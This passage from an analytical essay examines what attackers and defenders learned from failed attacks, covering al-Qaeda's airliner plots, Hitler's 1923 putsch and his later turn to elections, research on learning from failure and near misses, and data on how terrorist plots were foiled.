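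Al-Qaeda also learned from tests that its opponents did not recognize as tests. Around New Year 2000, Tawfiq bin Attash, a Yemeni known as Khallad, took a box cutter onto flights in East Asia to see whether anyone would stop him. A security officer in Hong Kong opened his bag, glanced inside and let him through.

### What the Americans knew and did not use

The United States responded to the Manila plot mainly by prosecuting the plotters. An American court convicted Yousef in 1996, which kept an experienced bomber in prison. Investigators made much less use of the plotters' ideas. Abdul Hakim Murad, an accomplice whom the Philippine police had arrested, told investigators that he and Yousef had discussed flying a plane into CIA headquarters. A journalist later reported that a Philippine officer claimed to have passed information about such plans to American officials, but the Commission found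 no sign that anyone in the American government had recorded or shared it.

An analyst in 1995 could not reasonably have been expected to predict the attacks of 2001 from one prisoner's remark, since most plotters' ideas come to nothing. Still, the security checks in use on 11 September show how little the idea had affected aviation security. A computer system picked out about half of the hijackers for extra attention, and the airlines took precautions with their checked luggage as a result. Those precautions were meant to stop people who put a bomb on a plane and don't board it, but the hijackers boarded and had no bomb in their luggage.

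The CIA also had a more direct chance to interfere. In January 2000 it tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, to a gathering in Kuala Lumpur. He flew on to Bangkok with two other men, and CIA officers there found out too late to follow them. In March the CIA learned that one of the others, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It did not tell the FBI or ask the State Department to put him or al-Mihdhar on its watchlist.

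The third man was Khallad. He was in Bangkok to collect money from two members of Nashiri's team, days after their boat had sunk in Aden. Had the Americans known about the boat, they might have looked harder for the people behind it and the men travelling with them. This is guesswork, but the CIA did become interested in Khallad again in January 2001, during the Cole investigation. Missing the failed attack may therefore have harmed the defenders well beyond Aden.

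In this sequence, s was fairly high for the network but low for Yousef. A was well above 1, but only partly because of learning. D stayed near 1 for aviation security, and the most useful obstacle was probably the ordinary visa system, which the Manila plot had not changed. The attackers revised their plan first, and the defenders strengthened cockpit doors against forced entry only after the attack had succeeded.

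### Five attempts on airliners

After September 2001, people working with al-Qaeda or its branches kept trying to destroy airliners. Their opponents were now paying attention, so these attempts are a better test of what happens when both sides learn.

| Attempt | How it ended | What defenders changed afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2001: Richard Reid takes a bomb in his shoes onto a flight from Paris to Miami | He can't set it off, and crew and passengers overpower him | American screeners check more shoes, and from August 2006 all passengers have to take them off |
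| August 2006: a British group plans to take liquid explosives onto transatlantic flights | Police who have been watching the group arrest its members | Airports ban liquids from the cabin within hours, and later allow small containers |
| December 2009: Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab takes a bomb in his underwear onto a flight from Amsterdam to Detroit | The bomb burns him but does not explode, and crew and passengers overpower him | The United States speeds up the installation of body scanners and makes it easier to put people on watchlists |
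| October 2010: al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch sends two bombs as air freight, hidden in printers | Saudi intelligence passes on a warning, and police find the parcels in England and Dubai | The United States blocks freight from Yemen, bans large printer cartridges from passenger planes and starts to collect data on parcels before loading |
| Spring 2012: the Yemeni branch prepares an improved underwear bomb | The man it picks as the bomber is an informant, and he hands the bomb over | The FBI examines the intact device, but passengers face no comparable new rule |

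The parcels count as a failed attack because they were already travelling by air when the warning came. Only the plots of 2006 and 2012 were foiled before launch.

The attempts in the table were only partly a contest in which defenders closed one gap and attackers found the next. Different people were behind them, and the 2006 plan resembled the Manila plot more than Reid's attempt. The last three attempts are the best evidence of learning. The Yemeni branch, al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, organized all three, and American officials believed that Ibrahim al-Asiri had built the bombs for each. The branch went from a bomb on a passenger to bombs in freight, which passenger body scanners could not find, and then back to an improved version of the first design.

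None of these revisions led to a successful attack, and nobody died in any of the five attempts. No airport checkpoint stopped any of them. Police and informants stopped three, and the other two bombs failed in the cabin, where crew and passengers subdued the bombers. Passengers had changed their own response on 11 September 2001, without a rule from any agency, when those on one of the hijacked planes heard by phone about the others and fought back.

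Screening may still have helped indirectly, because a bomber who has to hide a device from a detector can't choose it for reliability alone and has little opportunity to practise. This fits Kenney's argument about know-how, but it is only an inference here. The bombs may also have failed by chance. If a bomb that reaches the cabin has a 50% chance of working, two in a row will fail a quarter of the time, so two duds are weak evidence that the defenders had made these attacks difficult.

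The defenders' learning was uneven. In August 2009 the Yemeni branch tried to kill the Saudi prince who ran counterterrorism with a bomb hidden on the attacker's body, but it killed only the attacker. American officials heard about this failure, but airports were no better prepared for such a bomb four months later. Abdulmutallab's father had also warned the American embassy in Nigeria that November that his son was under the influence of extremists, but nobody put the son on the no-fly list. The Senate intelligence committee's report on the case, published in May 2010, listed 14 points of failure. Almost ten years after Kuala Lumpur, the agencies had again failed to use what they knew about a man to keep him off a plane.

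The defenders did better against the next two attempts, but much of the credit belongs to Saudi intelligence, which had sources inside the al-Qaeda branch. Infiltration may be the most valuable way for a defender to learn. In 2012 it let the Americans study a new bomb before it was used in an attack. But the advantage was fragile, because news of the operation leaked within weeks and the branch then knew it had been harbouring an informant.

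Other groups later got bombs onto planes by avoiding the passenger checkpoint. In October 2015 the Islamic State's branch in Egypt claimed the bombing of a Russian airliner over Sinai, which killed all 224 people on board. Investigators suspected an airport worker. In February 2016 al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's Somali affiliate, got a bomb onto a flight from Mogadishu with the help of airport staff, but the explosion killed only the bomber. There is no good evidence that either group was applying lessons from the five earlier attempts, but good screening makes it more attractive to recruit someone who can bypass it.

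For the Yemeni branch, s was close to 1 during these years. Abdulmutallab went to prison for life, but Asiri kept working until an American strike killed him in 2017. It is hard to say with confidence that A was above 1, because Asiri got better at hiding bombs but never destroyed a plane. D was probably below 1 by 2010, mainly because of informants. Defenders seem to have learned at least as much from these failures as the attackers did, judging by the chance that the next attack would succeed.

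### The $4,200 failure

The Yemeni branch denied that the printer bombs had failed. In November 2010 its English-language magazine, *Inspire*, said the operation had cost $4,200 and argued that it would force the West to spend billions of dollars on new security. By this reasoning, many small, cheap attacks could drain the enemy's economy whether or not the bombs went off.

The claim has some merit. If a new rule delays each of 600 million passengers a year by one minute, they lose 10 million hours. Even at $10 an hour, that is $100 million a year, excluding equipment such as scanners. Such rules can also last for decades. American airports stopped requiring everyone to take off their shoes only in July 2025, more than 23 years after Reid's attempt. The formula s × A × D leaves out these costs.

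But the branch had sent real bombs, so it had good reason to play down the failure once police seized them. In the same magazine issue, it also claimed to have brought down a cargo plane in Dubai that September, but investigators found no sign of a bomb. The $4,200 also leaves out the cost of running a hunted organization in Yemen. And defenders decide how much to spend in response. They can overreact to a cheap failed plot, but they can also drop a rule that isn't worth keeping, as the Americans eventually did with the rule that airline passengers remove their shoes for screening. The branch could annoy its enemies this way, but it had no evidence that doing so would make them leave the Middle East.

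### Did al-Qaeda revise its strategy too?

Everything so far concerns methods. Fürstenberg and Görzig examine whether al-Qaeda was also capable of double-loop learning by tracing its strategic evolution and that of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), a Syrian faction that eventually broke away from it. In her separate work on the Egyptian group Gamaa Islamiya, Goerzig (the same scholar, spelled differently) describes al-Qaeda's reactions as a "less evolved single-loop learning system". Both judgments can be right because they concern different parts of the movement, so the answer seems to depend on who counts as al-Qaeda.

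There is little sign that al-Qaeda made deep changes before 2001. According to Cox, bin Laden wanted the 1998 bombings of two American embassies in East Africa to provoke a huge overreaction that would rally Muslims to him. Instead, the United States fired some cruise missiles, and even other extremists criticized him because the bombs had killed so many Muslims. Cox thinks he chose a warship, the USS Cole, as his next target partly to avoid killing Muslims. After that attack, bin Laden dispersed his deputies and moved from house to house, expecting American strikes that never came. In February 2001 a source told American intelligence that a man who was probably bin Laden kept complaining that the United States had not attacked, and said he would launch something bigger if it did not.

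Bin Laden changed the target and then the scale of his attacks, but he kept the theory that a big enough provocation would work, which is single-loop learning about strategy. The attack on the Cole had succeeded but had not provoked the United States into overreacting, and he took this as a reason to provoke harder. When the United States finally did overreact, he lost his base in Afghanistan.

Al-Qaeda made deeper changes after 2001. *Towards Global Jihadism* describes how it adapted its strategy, ideology and structure, and increasingly enabled other people's violence. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *How Terrorist Groups Learn* says that al-Qaeda's affiliates took over badly governed areas and tried to win local support. In Syria they presented themselves as milder than the Islamic State. In letters that American forces found in his house in 2011, bin Laden worried that affiliates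 were alienating Muslims by killing so many of them. He was seriously reconsidering how to win, but he still wanted to concentrate on attacking the United States.

These changes are hard to trace to any failed attack. The pressure to change came from losing territory and leaders, from the unpopularity of attacks that had worked, and from competition with the Islamic State. The new approach also did not reliably make al-Qaeda stronger. The Foreign Policy Research Institute expected it to thrive in its fourth decade, possibly under bin Laden's son Hamza, but the United States announced Hamza's death in September 2019.

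HTS is the best case for double-loop learning. Its leaders broke with al-Qaeda in 2016, gave up the global campaign against the West to concentrate on Syria, and overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. Some of al-Qaeda's members were therefore able to question its aims, but they had to leave to pursue different ones. Al-Qaeda's leaders denounced the split, and the organization kept its aims.

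## What did Hitler and the Weimar state each learn from the putsch of 1923?

Adolf Hitler's attempt to seize power in Munich in November 1923 failed within a day, yet a little over nine years later he was chancellor of Germany. It is only partly true, as people often say, that he succeeded because the failed coup taught him to seek power through elections. The new strategy brought him almost nothing for five years, and he never won a majority in a free election.

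### The coup and the trial

In 1923 the Weimar Republic, Germany's first democracy, faced hyperinflation, a French and Belgian occupation of the Ruhr and Communist risings. Bavaria was quarrelling with the national government in Berlin. Gustav von Kahr, who ruled Bavaria with emergency powers, and the local army and police commanders wanted an authoritarian government in Berlin. According to USHMM's *Beer Hall Putsch (Munich Putsch)*, they hoped others would take the risks. Hitler, the leader of the Nazi Party, feared losing the initiative to them. On the evening of 8 November he burst into a beer hall where Kahr was speaking, took the three men into a side room and bullied them at gunpoint into backing his march on Berlin.

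While Hitler was out of the building, the retired general Erich Ludendorff, his most famous ally, let the three men go because they promised to cooperate. They promptly turned the police and army against the coup. The next day about 2,000 of Hitler's supporters marched into the city centre, where the Bavarian police stopped them with gunfire. Ziegler's *Beer Hall Putsch (Hitlerputsch), 8-9 November 1923* counts 20 dead: 15 putschists, four policemen and a bystander. The police arrested Hitler two days later.

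The case belonged in the national court in Leipzig, but Bavaria got the trial held in Munich. *Hitler, 1889-1936* (Kershaw, 1998) explains that Bavaria's leaders cared so much about the location because Hitler claimed that Kahr and the two commanders had planned a march on Berlin with him for months, and the army had been training his paramilitaries. "What can they do to me?" he asked a visitor during the trial. In court, he could speak for hours at a time and question witnesses at length. *The 1924 Trial of Adolf Hitler (the "Beer Hall Putsch Trial")* (Linder) reports that the judges closed the courtroom when the evidence threatened to embarrass the government.

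On 1 April 1924 the court convicted Hitler of high treason and gave him five years, the minimum sentence, with parole possible after six months. The lay judges had agreed to convict him only if he got the minimum and a prospect of early release. The verdict did not mention the policemen killed in the putsch. Hitler was still on probation for an earlier breach of the peace, so the law barred him from getting probation again. The presiding judge, Georg Neithardt, ignored this, though he had also presided over the earlier case. The law also required the court to deport foreigners convicted of high treason. Hitler was Austrian, but the judges let him stay because he had fought in the German army and felt German. He left prison on 20 December 1924, about 13 months after his arrest.

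So s, the chance that the attacker can try again, was close to 1, largely because of the court. The trial also made Hitler famous, and publicity from the failed coup was already winning votes that spring. In Bavaria's state election, a list standing in for the banned Nazi Party won 17% of the vote, and 34% in Munich. Raim reports that the list came first in the Upper Bavarian town of Murnau.

### From an armed coup to elections

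According to USHMM, Hitler learned that the Nazis could not overthrow the republic without the army and police, because the army would oppose an armed attack. He also learned that the Nazis had to lead the nationalist far right rather than share its leadership, and that he had to be their undisputed leader. Kershaw adds that the putsch confirmed Hitler's belief in propaganda and mass mobilization, and taught him not to depend on officers and politicians who could use him and then drop him.

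Ernst Röhm, who had taken part in the putsch and was running the party's stormtroopers while Hitler was in prison, drew a different lesson from its failure. He gathered paramilitary groups into a new organization, which he wanted to be independent of the politicians, and told Ludendorff that Germany's freedom would never come from "mere chatter and bargaining". The coup failed because the army opposed it, but one could conclude either that the Nazis needed a better private army or that they should stop trying to fight the regular one. RAND describes this problem, causal ambiguity, in terrorist groups.

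Hitler at first supported colleagues who opposed taking part in the national election of May 1924, according to *Fascism in Germany* (Blick, 1975), a Marxist history. Other Nazis ran anyway, on a joint list with a north German nationalist party, and won 32 seats in the Reichstag, the national parliament. Hitler accepted elections only later, so he may have learned as much from his colleagues' success as from his own failure.

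After his release, Hitler promised the Bavarian authorities that he would obey the law, and they lifted the ban on his party. He refounded it in February 1925. In a speech on 27 February, quoted by Blick, he said the party should stop fighting many opponents at once and concentrate on Marxism, which for him included the moderate Social Democrats. He said he would measure success by the destruction of Marxism rather than by votes. He and Röhm soon fell out over the stormtroopers, the SA, and Röhm eventually left for Bolivia.

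Hitler made his most public promise that his party would seek power only by legal means in September 1930, eleven days after its first great election success. He was testifying under oath in Leipzig at the trial of three young officers accused of spreading Nazi propaganda in the army. He added that once the party had won, it would set up its own court, and heads would roll. Anyone listening could tell that he was promising to obey the constitution only until he held power.

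Kershaw cautions that Hitler never ruled out taking power by force. He kept it as an option alongside the legal route, provided the army was on his side. His turn to the legal route still counts as double-loop learning, because he changed his strategy and not just his method. His aims hardly changed, though. The putschists had wanted a dictatorship, concentration camps and citizenship based on race, and Hitler's government introduced all of these within two years of taking office.

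### Did Hitler talk about holding his nose?

The best-known statement of the new strategy comes from Kurt Lüdecke, an early Nazi who raised money for the party abroad. His 1937 memoir, *I Knew Hitler*, describes a visit to Hitler in prison. In the version on Famous Trials' *Remarks of Adolf Hitler In and About Landsberg Prison*, which dates the visit to May 1924, Hitler says that "we shall have to hold our noses and enter the Reichstag". He says that outvoting the other parties might take longer than outshooting them, but that their own constitution would guarantee the result.

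Blick prints nearly the same words, but *The Nazi Take-Over*, a short online text, doesn't name Lüdecke and has "outwitting" instead of "outvoting". "Outwitting" makes Hitler sound as though he was already planning to trick the other politicians. Lüdecke more likely wrote "outvoting", since both other versions have it and the passage goes on to predict a Nazi majority.

Both shorter versions also leave out lines that appear in the Famous Trials version, where Hitler says that "we have thirty-two Reichstag deputies under this new program" and that conditions in the country have changed radically. With these lines included, he seems to be responding to the election earlier that month at least as much as to the putsch.

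There are reasons to doubt Lüdecke's account, although he did know Hitler and work for him. Layton (1979), in *Kurt Ludecke and I Knew Hitler*, cites an Italian diplomat's telegram from October 1923 that calls him Hitler's "plenipotentiary", and independent evidence for two gatherings described in his book. But such documents can't confirm what he and Hitler said to each other in prison. Reviewers in 1937 were divided, and one complained that "one can't believe him". According to Ridley (2024), in *Hitler’s Allies in the U.S*, Lüdecke had lived by swindling people, mostly women, before the First World War. By 1937 he had fallen out with the Nazis and fled, and he was trying to make his name as a writer, as the publisher Pen & Sword notes.

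He was also writing in English about a German conversation 13 years earlier, when he already knew the outcome. His account is slightly more credible because he has Hitler predict a majority, which the Nazis never won on their own, and a man inventing a prophecy in 1937 could have chosen one that came true. The passage is reasonable evidence that Hitler was considering elections in 1924, because his party's later conduct supports it, but it is poor evidence of his exact words and can't show that the failed coup changed his mind.

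### How much did the new strategy explain?

The table's 1924 and 1928 results come from Hodder Education Magazines' *Was the Depression the main reason for Nazi electoral success*. The article credits the 1924 votes to the Nazi Party alone, but the party was banned and its candidates shared lists with other nationalists.

| Reichstag election | Nazi share of the vote | Seats | Circumstances |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
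| May 1924 | 6.5% (joint list) | 32 | A month after the verdict |
| December 1924 | 3.0% (joint list) | 14 | The currency is stable and Hitler is still in prison |
| May 1928 | 2.6% | 12 | Three years after he refounded the party |
| September 1930 | 18.3% | 107 | The Depression has begun |
| July 1932 | 37.3% | 230 | Unemployment is near its peak |
| November 1932 | 33.1% | 196 | Unemployment is still very high |
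| March 1933 | 43.9% | 288 | Hitler is chancellor and his opponents are being attacked and jailed |

The party followed the same basic strategy from 1925 to 1932, but its vote first stagnated and then rose to 14 times its 1928 level. A strategy that hardly changed can't by itself explain that rise. The obvious change was the Depression, when average registered unemployment rose from about 1.4 million in 1928 to about 5.6 million in 1932. If the party had collapsed in 1928, we would probably conclude that Hitler had learned the wrong lesson from the putsch.

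The Depression can't be the whole explanation either. The Nazis had already won 11% in the state of Thuringia in December 1929, when the Depression was only starting. The Communists also gained from it, but only from 10.6% in 1928 to 16.9% in November 1932. The Nazis' older rival on the nationalist right, the German National People's Party, lost about half its share in 1930. So it mattered which party was ready to win angry voters, and the Nazis had spent the years when they won few votes building an organization across the country. They could hardly have done this while planning another coup, since the authorities would have banned the party again.

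The effect of street violence on the Nazi vote is harder to assess. By 1932 the SA had several hundred thousand members, who fought Communists and Social Democrats and broke up meetings. They also made the country look as though it was falling apart, while Hitler promised to restore order. The violence must have frightened some voters away, and nobody can say how many votes the party would have won without it. But the party was certainly not following the purely peaceful strategy Hitler had described in court.

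Hitler needed conservative allies as well as votes to become chancellor. In the November 1932 election the Nazis lost two million votes, and many observers thought the party had peaked. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler anyway on 30 January 1933. Franz von Papen, a conservative former chancellor, had persuaded Hindenburg that a cabinet with only two other Nazis would keep Hitler under control. Even in the March 1933 election, held amid arrests and intimidation, the Nazis needed their conservative allies for a majority.

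Hitler's success in elections made him too important for the conservatives to ignore, and they then put him in power. He had also needed the support of men like them in 1923, but he tried to get it by threatening Kahr and others with a pistol, and they abandoned him within hours. In 1933 Hindenburg and Papen willingly made him chancellor, and by the time they might have wanted to remove him, they no longer could.

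### What did the state learn?

The putsch of 1923 failed mainly because the army and police would not join it. The republic had little to learn about the danger of coups, because it had already survived a right-wing coup in 1920 and several Communist risings. Any new lesson was that a movement defeated by force could still win votes.

Some of its measures did address that danger. Bavaria banned Hitler from speaking in public in March 1925, less than two weeks after his comeback speech, and Prussia and several other states followed. The bans kept him from using his greatest talent. According to Kershaw, he had addressed more than thirty mass meetings by the end of 1920. But Bavaria lifted its ban in 1927 and Prussia in 1928. Lifting the bans seemed reasonable because the party was then at its weakest, but it meant they were gone before the Depression made his speeches so effective.

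The party ban was less useful. It didn't stop Nazis from standing on other lists in 1924, and the authorities lifted it once Hitler promised to act legally. They treated his promise not to attempt another coup as if it meant he was no longer a danger to the republic.

Bavaria's politicians did learn from the putsch. According to Ziegler, the state government under Heinrich Held, who took office in June 1924, became Hitler's fiercest opponent. But Hitler increasingly campaigned elsewhere in Germany, so this opposition protected Bavaria better than it protected the republic. Prussia, by far the largest state, also understood the new strategy. In 1930 it barred its civil servants from joining the Nazi Party, and its interior ministry compiled a long case that the party was treasonous despite its legal tactics. National prosecutors never brought that case to trial.

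In April 1932 the national government banned the SA. Two months later Papen, who had just become chancellor, lifted the ban because he wanted Hitler to tolerate his government. Political violence killed about a hundred people in Prussia over the next few weeks. On 17 July a Nazi march through a Communist district of Altona, near Hamburg, ended with 18 deaths. Papen used these deaths as a pretext to depose Prussia's government, which controlled Germany's largest police force and was the republic's strongest remaining defender.

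The Weimar state was too divided to draw one lesson from the putsch. The lifting of the party ban is consistent with a state that had learned how to stop coups while the danger moved to elections, but officials in Prussia understood that danger and lacked the power to deal with it. Hindenburg and Papen had the power, but they disliked the republic and thought they could use Hitler against it. Bavaria's leaders had made much the same mistake in 1923. The state also did not purge sympathetic judges and officials, though governments often purge their armies after failed coups.

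Of the state's missed chances to stop Hitler, enforcing his prison sentence needed the least foresight. Even the minimum term, served in full, would have kept him locked up until November 1928. The far right split into quarrelling factions while he was away, so a longer absence might have weakened his party permanently. Blick quotes Hitler's claim in 1933 that only an opponent who understood the movement and crushed it brutally at the start could have stopped it, and a similar remark by Joseph Goebbels. Both men were crushing their own opponents and had good reason to recommend brutality, but enforcing an ordinary sentence would have been a much milder step.

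### Substitution of arena

After the putsch, Hitler switched from coups to elections and deals with conservatives. Nothing suggests that he got better at coups. He never tried another, and the army could probably have stopped him in 1932 as it had in 1923. The new approach suited him, and the state could not counter it by shooting at marchers.

To include substitution in the formula s × A × D, let p be the chance that the first coup would succeed and q the chance of taking power by another route. If the attacker picks the better option, then:

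(risk that the attacker later succeeds) = s × (the larger of p × A × D and q)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that p was 10%. The attacker learns nothing about coups, so A is 1, and the defender becomes five times better at stopping them, so D is 0.2. A second coup would have a 2% chance of success. If elections offer a 4% chance, the attacker chooses elections. Then a depression raises the chance of winning power through elections to 30%. With s at 1, the risk is now three times what it was before the first coup, even though only the defender has learned anything about coups. Someone who overlooked the switch to elections would need an A of 15 to explain the 30% risk.

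A defender's lesson is irrelevant once the attacker changes methods, but it may have prompted the change, which can still be valuable. Hitler took eight years after refounding his party to gain power by the electoral route. Those years gave voters, prosecutors and rival politicians many opportunities to stop him, whereas a successful coup would have given them almost none.

Hugo Chávez also turned from a coup to elections, in Venezuela. On 4 February 1992 Chávez, then a lieutenant colonel, led a coup that failed to capture the president. He surrendered and became famous through a brief television appearance, in which he told his comrades that they had not achieved their objectives "for now". His allies tried another coup without him that November, and it failed too. A new president released him in 1994 after two years in prison. Like Hitler, he at first opposed taking part in elections. He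 changed his mind in 1997, when Venezuela's established parties were deeply unpopular, and won the presidency in December 1998 with 56% of the vote. Hitler never won a majority in a free election, and the two men's aims were very different. But news coverage of a failed coup made both men famous, both spent a short time in prison, and both later gained support from voters who had lost patience with the existing parties.

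These two cases show that a failed coup can be followed by a successful election, but not how often. Both are famous because of how they ended, so they aren't a representative sample. Other German putschists were less successful. Wolfgang Kapp, who led the coup of 1920, died in custody two years later while awaiting trial. Bruno Buchrucker, who led another failed putsch a month before Hitler's, went to prison and never became an important politician. Ludendorff marched with Hitler, stood trial beside him and was acquitted, but when he ran for president in March 1925 he got 1.1% of the vote.

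## When do defenders learn from an attack that failed?

Hitler's 1923 putsch failed when police stopped his march. Most failed attacks are, like this one, a success for the defender, so which side learns more may depend on whether people learn more from failure or from success. Management researchers and psychologists have both studied this question, and the best-known results in the two fields are opposite.

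### Rockets and quizzes

In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai studied how the past successes and failures of organizations that launch rockets into orbit affected their later launches. They concluded that the organizations learned more from failures than from successes and kept those lessons longer. If the same is true of armed groups and their opponents, a failed attack should teach the attackers more than the defenders, because the attackers are the ones who failed.

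*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* raises a serious doubt about the statistics behind such findings. The usual method uses the running totals of past successes and failures to predict the next result. To test it, the researchers simulated 1,000 events, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier results. The simulation involved no learning, but the method still showed evidence of it. In their example, each earlier failure seemed to cut the chance of another by about three percentage points, which is more than the full 1% risk.

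The reason is visible when events are grouped by how many failures came before them. That count rises after each failure, so every group is a run of successes ending in one failure, except that the last group may have no failure yet. Within a group, failure therefore always comes after the most successes. Under this method, that pattern looks like evidence that successes make people careless and failures make them careful. When the researchers repeated the simulation 1,000 times, most of the results looked statistically significant.

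They then examined how the next few operations went after a failed one in real liver transplants. They found no direct evidence of learning from failure, and in some versions of the analysis one failure made another more likely. They did not recalculate the rocket results, which may still be right but are much weaker evidence than they first appear.

Lauren Eskreis-Winkler and Ayelet Fishbach's *Not Learning From Failure* (2019) covers five studies in which 1,674 participants answered questions with two possible answers and then heard whether they were right. With only two options, participants could work out the correct answer from either result. But a later test showed that they had learned less from hearing that they were wrong. In *Oops!*, Eskreis-Winkler describes one version in which more than 300 telemarketers answered ten questions about customer service.

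This result is disputed too. *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* attributes it to the scoring of one of the main tasks. If half the participants learn from whatever feedback they get and the other half ignore it and stick to their first answer, everyone told "right" passes the later test but only half of those told "wrong" do, although both groups contain the same proportion of learners. An experiment without feedback produced the same pattern. In their *Reply to “A Tendency to Answer Consistently Can Generate Apparent Failures to Learn From Failure”*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach accept that sticking to a first answer can explain the results of some tasks, but they reject that explanation for their original task.

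Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach have since suggested two reasons why failure is a poor teacher. In *You Think Failure is Hard?* (2022), they argue that people look away from failure to protect their egos, and that failure gives less direct information than success, which makes it harder to learn from. The second reason applies well to attackers, who learn from a working bomb that the whole design works but from a dud only that something in it doesn't.

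An attack can fail even when security is bad, so defenders' success doesn't necessarily give them the advantage in learning. A quiz participant who hears "right" has chosen the right answer, but a defender sees the airport still standing whether the guards stopped the bomber or the bomb was a dud. Defenders who learn readily from success will sometimes wrongly conclude that bad security works.

### Disasters that almost happened

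In a near miss, luck helps prevent great harm. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count such events as successes and feel safer afterwards. They asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose mission had succeeded, failed or escaped failure by luck. The lucky manager got about the same rating as the successful one.

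In October 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Atlantis's fuel tank during launch and hit one of its booster rockets. Atlantis landed safely, and NASA kept flying. The following January foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia, which broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators then went through 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Much the same fault caused both foam strikes, but only the second prompted an inquiry on this scale.

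Near misses do not always make people complacent. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, gave people scenarios about a house in a hurricane's path, a Caribbean cruise and an oil rig facing a storm. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur took it as a sign of resilience and made riskier decisions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this tendency, because people then took it as a sign of vulnerability. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, gives the example of a house that escapes a mudslide because some trees happen to be in the way. Its owner can conclude that the house is safe, or that the next mudslide will miss the trees and hit the house. She thinks near misses mainly change how bad people expect a disaster to be, rather than how likely they think it is.

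Expertise may not help much. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes hurricane studies in which professional risk experts, like members of the public, took fewer precautions after a near miss. But these were mostly responses to imaginary situations, and people may behave differently when a real storm is coming. Dillon cites earlier research on two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated before Bertha, which missed the state, but this false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions when Fran approached later that year. A false alarm isn't quite a near miss, but one might have expected it to make people at least as complacent.

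It can also be reasonable to feel safer after an attack fails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defender thinks a checkpoint is equally likely to stop 90% of bombers or only 50%. The defender would then estimate a bomber's chance of getting through at 30%. If the checkpoint stops a bomber, the 90% figure becomes more likely, and the estimate for the next bomber falls to about 24%. But if a bomber gets through and his bomb fails to explode, the estimate should rise to about 43%. Nobody dies in either case, so a defender who looks only at the outcome will draw the same conclusion from both.

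A failed attack is also evidence that somebody wants to attack, so defenders may need to prepare for more attempts even if the failure gives them good reason to trust the checkpoint more.

*Near‐Misses and Future Disaster Preparedness* (Dillon, Tinsley and Burns, 2014) studied what leads people to see an event as showing resilience or vulnerability, since this affects how they prepare. Temperament may play a part. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, tested on 298 people, that measures a person's general tendency to see near misses one way or the other. Scores on the questionnaire predicted people's responses to a disaster scenario. An agency's response to a failed attack could therefore depend partly on which official reads the report.

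*Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events*, which combines a field study with two laboratory experiments, found that people saw less risk of a similar attack as time passed after a near-miss terrorist attack. They also came to think that the original attempt had been further from succeeding, which partly explained why they worried less. Their concern about terrorism in general faded more slowly, and new attempts revived it.

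How close an attempt came to succeeding does not change afterwards, so the decline in how close people think it came is an error of memory. The decline in perceived risk could be partly justified, because months without another attempt are some evidence that the danger has passed. But the attacker may also be waiting. If defenders relax over time, D (the factor for the defender's response) may be well below 1 for an attempt a week after the failed one, but close to 1 for an attempt three years later.

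### What stopped the plots that Dahl counted

Dahl collected 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. Attackers got as far as an attempt in only 15 of them. They called off nine themselves, and the public record doesn't make clear what went wrong in another 24. The authorities or other outsiders stopped the remaining 128, sometimes in more than one way.

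| What helped to stop the plot | Plots in the United States (89) | Plots abroad (39) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Monitoring of phones or the internet | 11 | 6 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officers | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
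| Public threats by the plotters | 5 | 0 |

American officials drew a different lesson from one of the 15 attempts, a bomb that failed to explode on a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009. A White House review concluded that the government had held the necessary information but had not "connected the dots", so the Obama administration set out to improve analysis. Dahl thinks this was the wrong remedy, because most plots fail when somebody tells the authorities precisely what the plotters are doing. He would rather the government collected more information of that kind, mostly within the United States, although he acknowledges that this raises questions about civil liberties.

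Dahl's figures support his account of how plots usually fail, but they can't show what would have stopped the plots that got through. In the Christmas Day case, officials might have kept the bomber off the plane if they had made better use of his father's warning to an American embassy. Dahl also acknowledges that he studied only unsuccessful plots. Police may have had informants near some successful attackers too, and without those cases nobody can say how much an informant improves the odds of stopping an attack.

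American investigators seem to have learned something about when to make an arrest. In September 2002 the FBI arrested six men from Lackawanna, near Buffalo, who had attended an al-Qaeda training camp but were not actively planning an attack. Many observers thought the government had overreacted. The investigation of a plot against the Fort Dix army base in New Jersey began in January 2006, after a shop assistant copying a videotape for customers saw men on it firing what he took to be automatic rifles and told the police the next day. The FBI placed two informants in the group and waited 15 months, until two members tried to buy machine guns. Five men were convicted of conspiring to kill soldiers. Dahl thinks that a few years earlier the FBI might have arrested the group soon after seeing the tape.

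This is single-loop learning, because the FBI kept its aim of stopping plots before launch but changed its methods. Waiting has its own risks. In September 2009 the FBI was following Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway, when city police asked an imam about him. The imam warned him within hours, and the FBI had to arrest Zazi sooner than it wanted.

Governments also use foiled plots to show that their policies work. In October 2005 the White House published a list of ten al-Qaeda plots that it said had been disrupted, and years later the public still knew little about several of them. *30 Terrorist Plots Foiled*, a report from the conservative Heritage Foundation, credits luck in only two of its cases and good police and intelligence work in the rest. That is the resilient reading, but the same report calls the authorities' handling of the Christmas Day case a startling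 failure, so one organization can hold both views.

Outsiders can't easily check such claims because agencies keep their methods secret to stop future attackers from learning from them. This secrecy can also keep lessons from colleagues who could use them, as it could in the IRA's cells.

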